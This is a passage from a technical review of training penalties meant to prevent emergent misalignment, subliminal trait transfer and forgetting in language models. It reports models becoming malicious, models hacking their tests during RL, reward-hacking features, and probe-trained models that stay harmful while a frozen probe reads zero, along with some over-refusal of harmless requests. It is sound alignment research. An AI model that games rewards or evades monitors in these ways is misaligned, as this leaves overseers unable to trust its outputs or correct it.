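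Activation patching, which involves running two models on the same text and copying hidden states from one into the other, gave more direct evidence. Ustaomeroglu and Qu copied the original model's layer-20 state into the misaligned model for every token it generated, leaving its weights unchanged. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent output and 2% refusals. The misaligned model's upper layers therefore could not produce the behaviour from normal hidden states, and whatever caused it was already present at layer 20. In another test, they patched only the prompt tokens, one layer at a time. Patching layers below 20 reduced misalignment more than patching layer 20 or above.

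Patching cannot distinguish changed feature meanings from uncovered directions, because both explanations place the cause at or below layer 20. The evidence against changed meanings is fairly weak. The SAE could still reconstruct the hidden states accurately after the longer training, but a feature could take on a different role in the model while the reconstruction stayed accurate.

The evidence for uncovered directions is stronger. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the selection on the model whose misalignment had returned, and found 20 features with an average steering score of 14%, compared with 24% for the original 20. They then retrained with a set of 100 features drawn from both models. Misalignment was still present over the longer runs, but it was consistently lower, as one would expect if the model had been using directions that the first penalty did not cover.

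The task itself may be one reason for the pressure to find another route. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) reports that general misalignment reaches a lower training loss than misbehaviour confined to the training task, and is more robust to perturbations. A model can learn the narrow version with the help of a KL loss. A penalty on 20 features discourages one form of the general solution, but the other forms keep their advantage over the narrow one.

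#### A result that points the other way

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice while steering its hidden states away from a misalignment direction. The steering raised misalignment from about 19% to 28%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, it raised misalignment from about 24% to 50%, while steering along random directions caused no increase.

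One possible reason is that training adjusted the weights to offset the steering, and the adjustment remained when the steering stopped. BLOCK-EM adds nothing to the hidden states, so it should not cause this rebound. Fine-tuning at right angles to a single misalignment direction, which is more like BLOCK-EM, did reduce misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments.

BLOCK-EM's experiments used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. For models fine-tuned on insecure code, Drake and Eberstadt found 3.4% misalignment with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning, and only LoRA made use of the misalignment direction. Features found in a LoRA run may therefore be the wrong ones to penalise when a developer trains all the weights.

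### What subliminal learning is

The trait-score corridor comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from training data with no visible connection to that trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues designed. The teacher is a model given a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) such as "You love cats". The researchers ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, then discard any output that refers to cats. They fine-tune another copy of the same starting model, the student, on the remaining sequences. After this training, the student names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal.

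Liu and colleagues (not the group that compared KL estimators) ran the experiment with several animals and with a teacher told to be "evil and misaligned". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, number sequences from an owl-loving teacher raised the share of answers naming owls from 1.1% to 30.7%. Sequences from the evil teacher raised the share of malicious responses from 0% to 29.5%.

The numbers can transmit a trait because the system prompt slightly changes the probabilities the teacher assigns to them. For any sequence, Liu and colleagues take its log-probability under the biased prompt and subtract its average log-probability under several neutral prompts. The average of this gap over the teacher's outputs equals the average KL divergence from the biased distribution to the neutral ones, so it cannot be negative. The student starts from the same weights and learns to make these sequences more probable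 without the prompt, which it can do by behaving as though the prompt were there.

Each sequence contributes very little. Across two traits and two models, the correlation between a sequence's gap and its effect on the trait in one update was only 0.05 to 0.27. Over 200 updates on groups of sequences sorted by gap, the correlation between the gap and the accumulated change in the trait was 0.77 to 0.85.

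The effect extends beyond numbers. Liu and colleagues found that mathematical solutions from a teacher that prefers owls raised the student's preference for owls to 18.7%, although code did not transmit it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that explains why the content can matter so little. If teacher and student share their starting weights, a small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. Transfer is much weaker between different models. In Liu and colleagues' tests, malicious responses reached 45% when Qwen learned from Qwen, but stayed below 1% when it learned from Llama or Gemma.

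### Reading a trait score from fixed answers

The corridor uses a fixed bank of questions and answers, so the model never has to generate anything for the measurement. The bank for owls has ten questions, such as "Name the animal you love most", each with the answer "Owl" and four alternatives. The bank for malicious responses has five questions, each with two malicious and two safe answers.

For question j, let a_j be the average log-probability per token of the answers that express the trait, minus the same average for the other answers. The trait score is a weighted sum:

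$$c(\theta)=\sum_j v_j\,a_j(\theta)$$

The weights v_j come from the model before fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues ran it on the bank under several biased and several neutral system prompts and recorded how each prompt changed each a_j. They used singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns of variation in a table of numbers, to discard minor variation. The weights are based on the remaining difference between the biased and neutral prompts, so a question counts for more if the biased prompts affect it more.

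The drift is c(θ) − c(θ_0), where θ_0 is the model's starting weights. If the ten owl questions were weighted equally, each v_j would be 0.32. Ordinary fine-tuning on the owl data produced a drift of 7.4, so under this weighting a_j would have risen by about 2.3 on each question, making "Owl" ten times as probable per token relative to the alternatives.

The loss is the corridor described earlier. Its tolerance on each side is one standard error of the questions' contributions to the starting score. This reflects how much the questions differ from one another, not how much the score would vary across harmless training runs. In practice the width hardly mattered. When Liu and colleagues halved it, doubled it and varied λ from 0.01 to 0.2 on the owl task, the final preference for owls stayed between 1.6% and 2.1%.

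They computed the penalty every five updates, with λ = 0.05 in the main runs. The frozen copy scored the bank only once, before training.

### What the corridor achieved

On Qwen, malicious responses fell from 29.5% to 6.4%, with no measurable loss of accuracy on the number task. The estimate is rough because it comes from three training runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, each tested on 160 responses. The original model had given no malicious responses, so keeping the score fixed did not fully prevent the behaviour from changing, even though the drift in the score was zero to two decimal places.

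The animal preferences make the same point in more detail. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the target animal.

| Animal (Qwen) | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1.1 | 30.7 | 1.7 |
| Cat | 1.7 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| Dog | 10.3 | 28.9 | 13.6 |
| Tiger | 7.9 | 16.1 | 2.2 |
| Whale | 0.6 | 48.1 | 0.3 |

The corridor removed most of the transferred preference in every row. But the rate for tigers ended well below where it started, although the average drift in its score was only −0.01. This would be acceptable to a developer who only wanted to prevent an increase, but not to one who wanted to preserve the original behaviour.

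#### The KL sweep

Liu and colleagues compared the corridor with a full-distribution KL penalty on the malicious-response task.

| Training on Qwen | Malicious responses (%) | Task accuracy (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.55 | 99.87 | – |
| Corridor | 6.45 | 99.88 | 0.0 |
| KL, coefficient 0.5 | 26.29 | 99.16 | −0.7 |
| KL, coefficient 1 | 20.06 | 96.36 | −3.5 |
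| KL, coefficient 1.5 | 13.58 | 93.38 | −6.5 |
| KL, coefficient 2 | 9.87 | 91.11 | −8.8 |
| KL, coefficient 5 | 3.57 | 87.55 | −12.3 |

The only KL setting with a rate at or below the corridor's lost about 12 points of accuracy. No setting matched the corridor's 6.45% exactly, but linear interpolation between the last two rows gives a loss of about 11 points at that rate, so the conclusion does not depend on the coarse sweep.

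Those points are harder to interpret because the accuracy is measured on the training sequences, which the student saw ten times. The teacher chose its numbers partly at random, so a student that predicts 99.9% of them has probably memorised most of them. The KL penalty interfered with that memorisation, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would interfere as much with learning a useful skill.

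#### The Llama runs

In the five animal-preference runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the corridor lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 4.3 points. It reduced the preference for owls from 17.8% to 0.6%, but the other four preferences were already below 1% after ordinary fine-tuning, so the penalty had little to prevent in those runs. On the malicious-response task, the corridor changed neither Llama's accuracy nor its rate of malicious responses, which was 0.6% with and without it.

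Liu and colleagues also tried projecting the updates, changing each one just enough to keep the predicted score inside the corridor. This also lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points on the Llama tiger task, so the shape of the penalty was not the only cause of the loss. On Qwen, projection reduced the preference for owls to 0.3%, versus 2.0% with the corridor penalty in the same comparison.

#### Penalising the absolute score

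One variant penalised the squared score instead of the drift, pulling the score towards zero rather than towards its starting value. The results on the owl task were almost identical.

| Penalty on Qwen, owl task | Final score | Drift | Owl preference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.71 | 8.32 | 15.4 |
| Corridor | −0.60 | 0.01 | 2.0 |
| Drift squared | −0.62 | −0.01 | 2.1 |
| Absolute score squared | −0.02 | 0.59 | 2.0 |

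The absolute penalty worked because the original model's score, −0.61, was close to zero compared with the 8.3 points that ordinary fine-tuning added. For a trait with a starting score of 5, the same penalty would push the model away from its original behaviour. The experiment therefore supports limiting the score but gives little evidence that the frozen copy was necessary.

#### How specific the effect is

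Liu and colleagues repeated the owl experiment with two control directions. Penalising a random direction at right angles to the owl score left the preference at 13.0%, not far below the 15.4% without a penalty. Penalising a direction built from the same questions with the animal labels shuffled lowered the preference to 2.5%, almost as far as penalising the real score did. The real owl score still drifted by 1.9.

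BLOCK-EM's random features had no such effect. The shuffled score probably worked because it still penalises changes in how the model answers questions about favourite animals. If so, part of the corridor's benefit comes from limiting changes in the model's answers on that topic, not from isolating a trait.

One of the bank's ten questions is identical to one of the 50 used to measure the behaviour, but this overlap cannot explain the result. Banks with different questions worked at least as well, leaving preferences of 1.0% and 0.9%.

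The corridor can also cover more than one trait. When a single teacher was both owl-loving and malicious, Liu and colleagues summed the two penalties. The preference for owls fell from 21% to 1.7%, and malicious responses from 43% to zero.

#### Traits nobody thought to measure

A developer can use a corridor only if they already know which trait to look for. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher's trait can appear in the student as a different trait, so scoring the student on the teacher's trait may miss the transfer.

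Egan and colleagues propose a method that starts without a named trait. They fine-tune the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compare the changes in the weights. Skills vary from dataset to dataset, but a trait that the teacher imposes on everything should appear in all of them to about the same degree. Dividing the average change by its variance across datasets therefore favours the trait:

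$$\hat u\propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

where Δ̄ is the average change and S is the covariance of the changes. A developer can exaggerate the resulting direction in the model, see which behaviour appears, and only then build a bank of questions for it. The method always returns some direction, whether or not the teacher had a hidden trait, so this inspection is essential.

### What would have to change for RL

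Both methods assume that the training text is fixed. In RL, the policy writes it, and the text changes as the policy does.

This affects BLOCK-EM's comparison most. Running the frozen copy on the policy's rollouts is easy, but the feature activations may depend on the text as much as on the model processing it. Suppose a deception feature has an activation of 0.9 when the policy writes a deceptive answer. In the frozen copy, the feature might have an activation of 0.8 on the same answer, but 0.1 on an answer the frozen copy wrote itself. Comparing the models on the policy's answer then gives a rise of 0.1, while comparing each model on its own answer gives a rise of 0.8. Because the penalty squares the rise, it is 64 times smaller when both models are run on the policy's answer. An RL version would need to compare average activations over responses that each model wrote to the same prompts,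 as EPPO does with energy loss.

The penalty might also have to move from the loss to the reward, so that it acts directly on which responses the policy writes. *IR³* (2026) shows one way to do this in RL from human feedback. It splits an estimate of the reward into a clean part and a part that comes from reward-hacking features, then subtracts a multiple of the hacking part. In one version, the multiplier adapts to keep hacking below a fixed ceiling, much as λ could in the hint example. To make this a reference penalty, a designer would have to set the ceiling using the frozen copy's own responses.

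The corridor needs less adaptation, because its questions and answers stay the same whatever the policy writes. A developer could add it to the RL loss as it stands and retune λ. But the bank may no longer measure the right thing, because it measures the probability of an immediate answer, while a reasoning model usually writes a chain of thought first. RL could leave the immediate answers unchanged and still alter what the model concludes after a thousand tokens of reasoning. Including saved chains of thought before the answers might improve the bank, but the policy's own reasoning would gradually become less like them.

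BLOCK-EM also requires a misaligned model to identify its features, and RL did not reliably produce one in UK AISI's experiments. A developer could reuse features from supervised fine-tuning, although nobody has shown that they transfer to a model that learned to cheat through RL. Alternatively, the developer could run RL without the penalty until the model misbehaves, select the features, and then start again with the penalty.

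Longer training is also a problem. In BLOCK-EM, misalignment returned within about 185 updates, and even the academic RL runs on mathematics described earlier lasted 250. Updates in the two kinds of training are not equivalent, but an RL run would probably need more than 20 features, with new ones chosen at intervals. Another option is to constrain the updates themselves. Deng and colleagues have done this in RL to counter reward hacking, but not to protect a named trait.

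Subliminal learning does occur in RL. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used GRPO to train student models of 1 to 2 billion parameters to write lists of invented words or numbers. A judge model with a hidden preference for one animal provided the reward, and the student saw none of the judge's text. They compared each run with one whose judge preferred a different animal. In 17 of the 46 combinations they could test, the student's preferences moved measurably towards its own judge's animal, even with a KL penalty against the starting policy.

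A typical shift changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by only about 7% after 80 updates. Ordinary RL moved the same measurement with a spread 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the hidden effect, and Kim and Choi could detect the trait only by comparing paired runs. A corridor wide enough to allow that ordinary movement would also allow the hidden preference, while a narrower one would mostly penalise changes unrelated to it.

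## What the penalties cost in learning, memory and computation

Storing a reference model and comparing the policy with it usually takes little memory and computation compared with the rest of training. The more serious drawback is that a penalty can stop the policy from learning the skill the developer wanted.

### Memory and computation

A frozen copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB of memory at two bytes per weight. Training every weight of that model with Adam, the usual optimiser, takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 112 GB, because the software also stores gradients, running averages and a more precise copy of the weights. The frozen copy needs none of these, so it increases memory use by about an eighth.

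The reference model also has to process every rollout once. A training update needs roughly three times the arithmetic of a forward pass, so the extra pass increases the update's arithmetic by up to a third. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that it adds only 11% to the update's time, because training uses the hardware less efficiently and takes as long as nine forward passes per example. The share is smaller still in RL, where generating the rollouts takes much of the time. RL produces new text at every step, so the developer can't score the text once and store the results, as in supervised fine-tuning.

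Developers who train a LoRA adapter don't need to keep a second copy of the model in memory. Switching the adapter off recovers the reference model, though the penalty still requires an extra forward pass. If an earlier adapter holds the supervised fine-tuning, the developer has to keep that adapter on or merge it into the weights, because switching off every adapter would recover the model from before that stage.

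The method of computing the divergence can affect memory use more than storing the frozen reference model does. For a 1,000-token response and a 150,000-token vocabulary, comparing full next-token distributions involves 150 million numbers per model, or 600 MB at four bytes each. An estimator such as k3 needs only one log-probability per token from each model, or about 4 kB per model. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, computed the full divergence during supervised fine-tuning and had to cut the per-GPU batch size from four to one.

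### What a targeted penalty needs besides

A targeted penalty may rely less on the reference model, since the developer can often measure the signal once and store it. But the developer also has to build and check the readout. In the hint example, the classifier misses 10% of real admissions, and measuring that miss rate to within four percentage points takes about 225 hand-labelled admissions.

The test prompts also take computation. Elcock and colleagues' RL runs used 128 prompts per update with 16 rollouts each, or 2,048 responses. Adding the 200 hint prompts to every update would increase the amount of generated text by about 10% and require 200 classifier calls. Measuring only every tenth update would reduce the extra text to about 1%, but the penalty would then use an older measurement.

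Finding an internal signal requires a one-off search. BLOCK-EM's search required 44,000 steered responses and a model that was already misaligned. Finding a single direction takes much less work. The persona vectors that Kaczér and colleagues used took under one GPU-hour to find.

### Five defences on the same tasks

Kaczér and colleagues (ICML 2026) made the broadest comparison of how much such defences hinder learning. They wanted a defence that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models through an API. It had to prevent emergent misalignment, keep the answers coherent and still let the model learn the customer's task, even a task that teaches narrowly bad behaviour. All but one of their experiments used supervised fine-tuning.

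They compared five approaches:

- **KL penalty.** The loss includes λ times the divergence from the original model, measured on the training examples.
- **Feature-space distance (LDIFS).** The loss includes λ times the squared distance between the two models' hidden states, at every fifth layer and every token.
- **Persona-vector steering.** The vector is the difference between the model's average hidden states when told to be evil and when told to be helpful. The software adds α times this vector during training and removes it afterwards, so that the weights have less reason to move in that direction themselves.
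- **Inoculation prompting.** During training, the system prompt tells the model that it is an evil, malicious assistant.
- **Interleaving.** The developer mixes ordinary, harmless examples into the training data.

The best form of interleaving, called Interleaving++, chooses its examples by comparing the original model with several that are already misaligned. With L for the average loss per token on an example's answer, the score is

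$$s=\frac{\bar L_{\text{misaligned}}-L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}}+\varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating. A high score marks an answer that the misaligned models find much less natural than the original does. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the trained model's answers less coherent, so Kaczér and colleagues filtered them out. In their example, scoring 10,000 candidates with four models takes 0.7 GPU-hours, and the 100 fine-tuning runs that reuse the selection take 80. That leaves out training the three misaligned models, which at the same rate would take another 2.4.

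#### Results on bad advice and insecure code

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA on four datasets, one of insecure code and three of subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Each dataset had 6,000 examples, with 5,400 used for training. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers to 24 general questions and to held-out questions from each dataset. The table averages the results over the four datasets. Narrow misalignment is the bad behaviour in the training data, so a higher figure means the model learned more of its task.

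| Defence | General misalignment, 7B (%) | Incoherent general answers, 7B (%) | Narrow misalignment, 7B (%) | General misalignment, 32B (%) | Narrow misalignment, 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 44.4 |
| KL, λ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 18.7 |
| LDIFS, λ = 1 | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 | – | – |
| Persona vector, α = 5 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 13.1 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 4.5 | 31.7 |
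| Interleaving, 5% extra data | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 5.2 | 41.2 |
| Interleaving++, 5% extra data | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 4.5 | 40.7 |

The KL penalty prevented over 90% of the general misalignment and gave the most coherent answers of any defence on the 7B model, but it also removed almost half of the narrow behaviour. Persona steering removed a similar share of the narrow behaviour on the smaller model and a larger share on the 32B model. Interleaving++ removed almost none of it. Each figure comes from a single run per dataset, so small differences mean little.

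LDIFS gave about the same results as no penalty at every λ from 0.01 to 1, including on the narrow task. This suggests that the penalty was too weak, so it is doubtful whether the result counts against feature-space penalties in general. BLOCK-EM, which also penalises squared changes in activations, used strengths in the thousands.

#### The arithmetic task that KL blocked

Kaczér and colleagues built a harmless task, OpSwap, to test what happens when the right answer is one the original model would almost never give. The model simplifies arithmetic expressions, and in three modified tiers the operators have new meanings. In the first of these, + and × swap meanings, so 4 + 2 is 8. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 30% to 38% on the modified tiers. With the KL penalty, the scores were 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. None of the other defences had this effect, and the KL penalty did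 no harm with the standard operators.

The result is in the expected direction, but its size is surprising. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.0001. If the software averages the task loss and the KL over tokens in the same way, the total loss at λ = 0.1 is lowest when the new model gives that token a probability of about 0.9, for either direction of KL. Minimising the total loss should therefore still teach the model the task. The size of the result may be because the code scales the two terms differently, or because training ended too early. Either way, λ = 0.1 can be a much stronger penalty in one codebase than in another.

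The KL penalty also did not lower the score on a more realistic test, answering questions about passages in Faroese. The model scored 0% before fine-tuning, 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 44.6% after fine-tuning with the KL penalty. The answers are extracts from the passage, so the model may have needed to change less than its initial score suggests. Kaczér and colleagues do not establish how often the penalty would interfere with real tasks.

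#### The reinforcement learning test

The one RL experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems, averaged over three seeds.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3 |
| GRPO without KL | 90.7 |
| GRPO, KL with β = 0.1 | 87.7 |
| GRPO, KL with β = 0.3 | 78.3 |
| GRPO, KL with β = 1 | 61.3 |
| GRPO, persona vector with α = 1 | 66.0 |
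| GRPO, persona vector with α = 5 | 38.3 |
| GRPO, inoculation prompt | 91.0 |
| GRPO, 5% interleaved data | 91.3 |
| GRPO, 20% interleaved data | 93.7 |

Persona steering, which had been among the best defences in supervised training, blocked learning entirely in RL. This is probably because the steered model generates the rollouts in RL, and if nearly all of them are wrong, there is almost nothing to reinforce. A defence that works in supervised training therefore needs a separate test in RL, if only to check that the model can still learn.

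These runs measured only the cost of each defence. The mathematics problems did not make the model misaligned, so there was nothing to prevent.

Kaczér and colleagues rank Interleaving++ first overall because it prevented most of the misalignment without harming performance on either kind of task. They base that ranking mainly on the 7B results. On the 32B model with 5% extra data, the KL penalty and persona steering both prevented more misalignment than Interleaving++, and choosing the extra examples carefully was hardly better than picking them at random. With 50% extra data, Interleaving++ cut general misalignment on the 32B model to 0.3%.

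In one variant of interleaving, the original model writes the answers to the harmless prompts. Training on those answers amounts to a forward KL penalty on a separate pool of prompts, but needs no frozen copy of that model in memory during training. With 5% of such data, the 32B model showed 5.1% general misalignment, slightly more than with Interleaving++, but only 1.8% of its general answers were incoherent, compared with 7.7% with Interleaving++.

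#### After the penalty is removed

A penalty that prevents general misalignment during training may leave the model close to it afterwards. According to Kaczér and colleagues, a 2026 study by Soligo and three co-authors found that very little further training without the KL penalty was enough for the misalignment to become general. Training on the same data still pushes the model towards the general solution over the narrow one, so a developer who fine-tunes in several stages would need to keep the penalty on in every stage that uses such data.

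### Why reasoning recipes dropped the KL term

*DAPO* (2025), an open RL system for long-chain reasoning, removed the KL term on the grounds that a model learning long chains of thought can move far from its starting point anyway. Its reward also comes from a rule that checks the final answer, so there is no reward model to over-optimise. *UloRL* (2025), a later recipe for very long outputs, also removed the KL term.

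*Scaling Up RL* objected that this argument applies mostly to models with no supervised fine-tuning. It has little bearing on a chat model that already refuses dangerous requests, because a rule that checks answers to mathematics problems does not test whether the model still refuses.

The other motive for removing the KL penalty is speed, and Lambert quotes the GLM-5 team as doing so "to accelerate RL improvement". In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his colleagues found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0.

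Other open recipes keep the penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1 among the large-scale recipes that use one. According to Lambert, the public training library Open-instruct uses a fixed β of 0.05, although he also shows a run from it with β = 0. Elcock and colleagues trained with β = 0.005. So a reviewer cannot tell from the term "GRPO" in a training report whether the run had a reference penalty.

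Mittal and colleagues also found that a lower β gave higher and steadier accuracy on mathematics. But their penalty pulled the policy towards a sharpened version of the base model, in which likely answers are even more likely. They found that training towards this target with no task reward was unstable, so the benefit of a lower β may not carry over to an ordinary reference model.

The benefit of removing the KL penalty can also be temporary. *APO* (2025) compared GRPO with and without the penalty on models that reason about images. The run without it scored higher at most steps on a visual mathematics test, but its score later began to fall while the other run's kept rising. The run with the penalty scored consistently higher on general benchmarks.

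### What RL preserves without a penalty

RL limits forgetting to some extent even at β = 0. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with supervised fine-tuning in some runs and GRPO with no KL term in others. They then tested every model on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models had kept far more of their old abilities than the supervised ones.

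Their explanation is that RL can reinforce only outputs the policy already produces. If several solutions earn full reward, RL tends to find the one closest to the original model, whereas supervised fine-tuning moves the model toward its example answers, however far away they are. They tested this on a small image classifier that had to tell odd digits from even ones, with any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original model's own predictions caused even less forgetting than RL. So RL's advantage came from finding a solution close to the original model, which supervised training can also do with the right labels.

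The R² of 0.96 between KL and forgetting that Lambert quotes also comes from that small classifier. For language models the R² was 0.71, so KL is a useful predictor of forgetting there but leaves 29% of the variance unexplained.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the KL penalty reduces forgetting. Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters were trained on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then checked for drops in performance on the other tasks, which included two safety datasets. The trade-off between gains on the trained task and losses on the others was much the same for GRPO with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0), except in the Llama models trained on instruction following. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model being trained generated new examples at the start of each epoch.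 A single set of examples from the original model was not enough.

Elcock and colleagues trained four models on mathematics or programming and measured 15 aspects of alignment, including refusals, truthfulness and power-seeking. The average change was 4.96 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 1.53 after RL. Adding a KL penalty to the supervised runs on two of the models lowered the average change from 4.68 points to 2.29 at β = 0.5, though it undid improvements as well as damage. The RL runs had a weak KL penalty and a learning rate two to four times lower than the supervised runs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to RL itself. Some behaviours also changed by more than the average. For example, RL made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to refuse jailbreaks but also more likely to invent facts.

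In all three studies, the reward came from checking the models' work on tasks they could solve honestly. A preference for nearby solutions is much less reassuring when the nearest way to earn the reward is an exploit. UK AISI's models learned to hack their tests both with and without the penalty.

### When KL does not stop the decline

A KL penalty can also fail to protect the skill that the developer is training. In *Where to Look*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to move through simulated rooms until its view matched a target photograph. After supervised fine-tuning on an expert's routes, with written reasoning for each step, the model succeeded in 24.8% of episodes. The researchers then used GRPO to reward it for choosing the expert's next action, one step at a time, with the fine-tuned model as the reference.

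Success fell to 9.4% at β = 0.01 and fell less, to 15.0%, under the stronger penalty of β = 0.05. At β = 0.01 the policy's action still matched the expert's 72% of the time, but an episode can take 30 or more decisions, and the policy had not been trained to recover from a wrong one.

The formula for the optimal policy shows why neither penalty could do much. Matching the expert earned 0.9 more reward than a valid but different action, so at β = 0.05 the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of choosing the expert's action over the other by e¹⁸, or about 66 million. A β large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model would also have stopped it learning from the reward. Changing the reward worked better. When Li and colleagues started from a stronger fine-tuned model and scored whole episodes in the simulator, success rose slightly, from 50.8% to 51.4%, with β still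 at 0.01.

### Choosing the strength

To set β or λ by a sweep, the developer trains with no penalty and with several strengths, each about three times the last, then plots the protected behaviour against task performance. Kaczér and colleagues' KL sweep on the 7B model gives the following averages over the four datasets. (One dataset's result at λ = 0.1 differs slightly from the one in their main comparison.)

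| KL strength λ | General misalignment (%) | Narrow misalignment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 14.9 | 36.2 |
| 0.03 | 10.7 | 34.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 19.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.3 |

Up to λ = 0.03, the penalty barely reduces how well the model learns the task, but more than half of the general misalignment remains. Raising λ from 0.03 to 0.1 removes most of the misalignment, but also almost half of the task learning. Above 0.3, a stronger penalty reduces task learning further with no added benefit. These are averages, and the effect varied by dataset. For insecure code, λ = 0.03 cut general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and left the narrow behaviour almost unchanged. For legal advice, the same strength cut general misalignment only from 25.3% to 18.4%.

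Two kinds of penalty can be compared only at equal task performance, so comparing one arbitrary λ with one arbitrary α would not show which is better. Persona steering at α = 1 left general misalignment at 5.3% and narrow misalignment at 32.4%. Interpolating between the rows of the table suggests that KL would leave about 9.5% general misalignment at the same level of narrow misalignment, so steering did better in these supervised runs. Comparing the trait-score corridor with KL required the same kind of interpolation.

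Shenfeld and colleagues did this more thoroughly, training dozens of models with different settings for each method. They then drew each method's Pareto frontier, the set of runs that no other run of the same method beats on both axes. If one method's frontier is above the other's throughout, the choice of settings cannot explain the difference.

The plot should also include checkpoints from the unpenalised run. Stopping early takes no work to implement, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments a KL penalty did no better than early stopping. A penalty is worth using only if its runs keep more of the protected behaviour than an unpenalised checkpoint with the same task score. Early stopping protects the behaviour poorly if the drift happens before the model learns the task, and Elcock and colleagues saw substantial drift in supervised fine-tuning by the time the model had learned its task.

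Picking the best of several runs also favours those that scored well by chance. In the hint example, the admission rate has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so the best of five equally good settings would look about three points better than it is. The developer should choose the penalty strength on one set of prompts and report the result on another. Kaczér and colleagues tuned their defences on the four datasets they also used for the final comparison, which may make the methods with more settings to choose from look better than they are.

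Testing five strengths with three seeds each takes fifteen runs, which few developers can do at full scale. Short runs can rule out a strength that blocks learning, as β = 1 did on the mathematics problems, but they miss one that fails only later in training. BLOCK-EM, for example, still appeared to work after one pass through its data.

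## Checking that the behaviour stayed and not only its measurement

A targeted penalty can stay near zero while the behaviour it should protect changes, as happened when misalignment returned under BLOCK-EM. RL changes both the model and the text it writes, so a readout that was accurate before training may not stay accurate.

In the hint example, the classifier measures the reference model's true admission rate of 80% as 73%. Suppose RL leads the policy to write phrases that sound like admissions without being admissions, and the classifier's false-positive rate rises from 5% to 40%. If the measured rate is still 73%, the measured drift and the penalty are both zero, although the true rate has fallen to 66%.

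This kind of failure has three possible causes:

1. The readout no longer fits the changed model. A probe, for example, may misread activations that training has moved.
2. The behaviour takes a form that the readout does not cover.
3. The text satisfies the scorer without being useful, for example because it repeats the same safe phrase.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, trained models against probes and compared fixed probes with ones they kept refitting. They wanted to change behaviour rather than preserve it, so they started with two models that complied with harmful requests. These were Mistral 7B Instruct, which has little safety training, and a Llama 3 8B model whose habit of refusing they had removed. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

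At each step the model writes responses, and the probe gives every token t a score z, which is positive if the token looks harmful or dishonest. The loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\max(0,\,1+z_t)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The probe term has a fixed target and reaches zero once every score is −1 or lower. Only the KL term compares the model with its frozen original. It uses forward KL on saved answers to ordinary instructions, 16 per step, so it protects general abilities without opposing change on harmful requests. As in RL, the model generates its own training text, but there is no reward, and the gradient passes through the probe into the weights.

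With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero but the behaviour remained. On StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how far a response helps with a harmful request, every model stayed above 0.40. With refitted probes, the score fell much further, and average performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following stayed close to the original. Fel, Kowal and colleagues found the same contrast in their own runs of the method (*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, 2026). After 50 updates, the score was 0.53 to 0.62 with a frozen probe and 0.05 to 0.07 with a refitted one. However, the models trained with refitted probes answered only 36% to 52% of harmless requests that looked dangerous.

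The frozen probe failed because training shifted the activations for harmful and harmless text in the same direction, leaving both on the harmless side of the probe's boundary. Suppose harmful responses score about +1, harmless ones about −1, and the probe flags anything above 0. If training lowers every score by 2, the probe flags nothing, although harmful responses still score higher than harmless ones.

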